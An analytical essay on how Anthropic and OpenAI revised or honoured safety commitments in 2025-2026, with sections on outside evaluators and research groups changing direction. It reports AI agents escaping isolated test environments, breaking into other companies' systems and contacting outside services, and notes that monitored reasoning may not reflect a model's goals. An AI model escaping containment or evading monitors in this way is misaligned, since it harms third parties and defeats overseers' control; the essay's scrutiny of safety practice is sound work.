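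Suppose each month of development raises the level of protection a developer's models need by 10 points, while its safety staff can add only 7. After six months, the staff are 18 points behind. If the developer stops work on new models, they will catch up in about two and a half months, but they will fall behind again once that work resumes. To stay level, the developer would have to permanently slow model development by 30% or speed up its safety work. It could also close the 18-point gap in an afternoon by lowering the standard.

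### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to become dangerous before those safeguards were ready.

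The pledge always had exceptions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The main practical test of the policy came in 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models would help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. The company responded mostly by improving its safeguards. It built filters to block dangerous questions and answers, and in May it activated stricter protections called ASL-3.

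Anthropic also lowered the target slightly. Version 2.2 took effect that same month and no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could manage such a theft and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users. This argument may well be right, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

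Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. The current version dates from July.

| | 2023 | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No general promise to pause | No general promise, but Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |
| Delays it still promises | – | If it has a clear lead, or if its main rivals all have strong safeguards | The same |
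| Stronger safeguards for later models | Required | Mostly recommended for the whole industry | The same |

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay cover only models that could largely automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a delay based on a clear lead also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has one. The company has not promised to delay in a close race with careless rivals, when a pause would be hardest.

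### The case for the change and against it

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

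Anthropic's main argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this had not happened yet, so it was lowering its target before missing it.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, reacted badly to Anthropic's new policy at first but came to agree with most of it. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise that nobody will honour. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could force it to stop.

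However, they think that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments that a leading developer was worried enough to lose money, and might have persuaded them to act. A company's report that the risk is too high is much easier to ignore if the company releases the model anyway. This possible influence on governments weakens the argument from competition, which assumes that a pause has no effect on anyone else.

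Zvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promise, and that breaking it makes it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. Anthropic could answer that the text always contained the exceptions, but Williams and Freund say that many readers took the pledge as binding and the company did not correct them.

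The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* notes that Anthropic released the new policy on the day Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum over military use. So in the same week, Anthropic kept one limit under severe pressure and gave up another before anyone had forced it to. Refusing the Pentagon put a contract and some customers at risk, while a long pause under the other limit would have stopped the company's main business.

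### Learning or drift?

One test of whether an organisation is learning or drifting is whether the evidence supports the specific change it made. Unclear test results are a reason to build better tests or to be more careful in doubtful cases, as Anthropic says it was. An impossible security standard is a reason to change that standard, but neither problem is a reason to drop the promise to pause. Only the argument from competition supports dropping it, and Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors. The new information was that governments would not step in as soon as it had hoped.

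The new goals are at least easy to check, because Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with target dates. One goal was to build an internal system that could get past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to try. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic did this in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic sets these goals itself, aims for ones it can achieve, and judges whether it has met them, and it does not have to stop anything if it fails.

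Anthropic must still report on its old standard, by publishing a risk report every three to six months that explains whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its weapons filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Under the old policy, the company would have had more reason to play such findings down.

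The changes to Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research are less reassuring. In 2025 the first threshold was a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 replaced this with a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall rate of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

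Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly improvement. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. The July revision made clear that a steady overall pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. But its models could do most of its research without reaching the threshold if progress from other sources slowed enough.

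On balance, Anthropic seems to have honestly changed its mind about what one company can promise, and to have lowered its target in doing so. It now tells outsiders more about its risks but promises to do less to reduce them. If it is wrong about competition, the public bears most of the extra risk, while the company gains the freedom to keep up with its rivals.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems. Around the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy.

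*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI responded. The company paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In the meantime, it isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its automatic monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

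OpenAI also set a rule that the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and that staff should stop the run if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The system relies partly on the reasoning that models write down as they work, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning is not always a true account of a model's goals.

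On 20 September, about a month later, an agent in a supposedly offline test contacted an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shut-off failed and staff stopped the test two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the August rule allowed. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, the written argument for why the test was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the internet.

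This time OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences further. The AI agents it used for these attacks found weaknesses in almost every internet connection it had kept for routine purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

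Training restarted on 1 October without live internet access. Models that need to practise using the web now work with stored copies of it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI added that it could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would have helped only a little in September, when most of the delay came before anyone stopped the test.

Unlike Anthropic, which changed its policy, OpenAI kept its standard during these pauses and stopped work until it believed it had met that standard. In September it also stated in advance the conditions for resuming. OpenAI staff had to show that training was safe before they could restart it, whereas NASA engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

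There are reasons not to give OpenAI too much credit for these pauses. Both followed incidents that would have embarrassed any company, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. The second pause lasted eleven days, which seems short given how many weaknesses it found. OpenAI has promised to keep frontier model training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be.

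OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, a change it announced on the same day as its August pause. The April 2025 version required it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the pause was close to what it had already promised. By November it had made the rules stricter by requiring safety cases and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. These additions matter less than whether the new version will still require a halt.

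David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one on Astra, resigned in protest. In an essay that Zvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that culture mattered more than specific rules. The late shutdown in September partly supports his view, since OpenAI already had a rule for that situation.

### Anthropic slows down after all

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. But Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. The company wrote to Congress that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests and not as evidence of misaligned goals. This claim is on Calvin's list of complaints in Zvi's account. Anthropic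 later withdrew from that position, and in its own September assessment it judged the behaviour misaligned. The tests had been set up wrongly, so the first explanation was partly true, which made it easy to adopt.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that companies let in outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on a pace, and that the United States seek cooperation with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him as saying this did not mean "halting model training or technical progress". Altman and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, supported the idea.

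In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei again rejected a pause but announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted to protect the model better from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

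The six-week delay is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the 2023 pledge was. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and nothing in the current policy seems to have required it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October.

Still, Anthropic could afford to wait after its share sale, when the news could no longer affect the offer price. Smaller research projects continued. If its safety work is permanently slower than its work on new models, as in the earlier example, waiting six weeks will close the gap between them only temporarily.

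Anthropic is also testing a rule that addresses the difference in speed. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In its scaling policy, Anthropic likewise recommends much more for the industry than it will do alone.

### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic has mostly judged for itself whether it meets its goals, but that has begun to change. METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, reviewed one section of the company's February risk report. In the spring it then ran a pilot study of misaligned AI agents at four developers, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

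In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Anthropic based this on eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October.

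METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

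METR's agreement is less comforting than it sounds, because an argument that relies on models' limited ability gets weaker with every new model. The review was also late for an industry where developers release new models every few weeks. It came out more than nine weeks after the report, which described the situation in July. Anthropic's November delay was meant to improve alignment and security. METR's criticisms would support that aim, but there is no direct evidence that the review led to the delay.

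In his September essay, Amodei promised to give an outside team much the same access as the employees who assess Anthropic's risks. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* reports that the team would be able to publish its main findings without the company's editorial control. Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. A second group, SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons, but it has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside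 evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

In his post on the November essay, Zvi says that the promise "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies are withholding some of the access they offered. He is right about the exclusions, but Anthropic gave METR access within five weeks and gave up its veto, so it has kept the most important part of the promise. The larger weakness is that developers still choose their evaluators and could end the arrangement, because no law requires it.

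### Are AI companies repeating NASA's mistakes?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies risk drifting towards disaster as NASA did. They identify four warning signs in the Challenger accident, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, and find all four in AI development: pressure to produce, treating past success as proof of safety, important information not reaching decision-makers, and weakening outside oversight.

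The comparison is useful in places. Developers write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. A released model that causes no catastrophe can also make the next model seem safer than it is.

But all three cases ended in disaster, so we cannot use them to estimate how often the warning signs lead to one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, and also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it examined, including aviation and healthcare. If the pattern is that common, finding it at an AI company is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. OpenAI stopped in September, whereas NASA's early response to the damaged rings was to keep flying.

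The paper's most useful contribution is a way to distinguish learning from drift. If a developer is learning, its rules should change in response to new information about safety, whereas drift should make them more permissive in response to competition. The record of changes to Anthropic's policy makes a rough test possible.

| Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments at least every six months instead of three; wider exception for rivals | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
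| March 2025 | No longer promises to define tests one level ahead | New threshold for help with state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | – |
| February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped | Regular risk reports, covering some unreleased models |
| April 2026 | – | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews |
| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

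The limits on what Anthropic may build have mostly loosened since 2024, while its reporting duties have mostly become stricter. This pattern does not clearly fit either learning or drift, though the table leaves out smaller changes, and one large change can matter more than several small ones.

The test also has a flaw. Barkett and colleagues would count it as learning if a developer qualifies its thresholds, but Anthropic's July qualification made its threshold for automated research harder to reach. They would count the February change as drift because it openly responded to competition. But if Anthropic is right that pausing alone makes the world less safe, information about its rivals is also relevant to safety. Applying the test fairly would first require settling whether Anthropic is right about this.

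OpenAI's pauses are easier to classify. Both came soon after new evidence of danger, and OpenAI then made its research environment stricter. By this test, OpenAI was learning, at least about how to contain its models.

### Two research groups that changed direction

Researchers who found that a method was not working made different choices from the developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, has worked since the 2000s on how to keep a very powerful AI safe. In 2017 it began a new research programme, most of which it kept secret. In December 2020 it announced that the programme had made much less progress than hoped, and that its leaders were looking for better options.

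MIRI had made so little of its work public that no outsider could have proved it had failed, and its donors might have kept funding it for years. But its leaders believed that failure could mean human extinction, so they had a strong reason to find out whether they were wasting their time. The third premise of the pessimistic argument implies the opposite.

MIRI took longer to find a replacement. In January 2024 it said it would put public communication and policy first, because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its team working on the mathematical foundations of AI agents left that year. In September 2025 two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

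MIRI changed its method but still wanted to prevent the same catastrophe. It can also clearly fail at its new goal, and so far it has, because governments have not imposed a halt. Book sales could easily become a more flattering measure of its progress, but it would be fairer to measure whether governments move towards the agreement MIRI wants.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, had a clearer result to respond to. It had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as anger or the French language. In 2024 the team had published more than 400 of them for others to use.

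In March 2025 the team reported testing whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. It compared them with a linear probe, which learns how much weight to give each of the model's original numbers. The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Detectors built from the autoencoders' features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar kinds. The team announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, but noted that they could still help people explore a model without knowing what to look for.

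In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should judge their methods by their performance on measurable tasks. That month DeepMind also released a new collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models. The release may be consistent with the team's position, since the team had never called sparse autoencoders useless and other researchers could use them for exploration.

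Both groups announced their own failures. Groups that quietly carry on with a useless method are much harder to notice, so these two cases do not show that AI safety researchers generally respond well. They do suggest why giving up a method can be easier than admitting to a missed safety deadline.

DeepMind's researchers had a simple alternative that did better in the same experiment. They lost some prestige but kept their jobs, computers and mission. MIRI had no such alternative and took about three years to settle on one, but nobody was waiting to take over the research it had stopped. Neither organisation had publicly promised that its method would work by a certain date.

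A developer whose safeguards are late has to hold back its most valuable product while its rivals keep selling theirs. It may also have to choose between breaking a public promise and losing staff or investors who want to proceed. OpenAI held back a product for two weeks in August and eleven days in September, and Anthropic did so for at least six weeks this winter. Neither company has yet had to wait long enough to lose its place among the leading developers.
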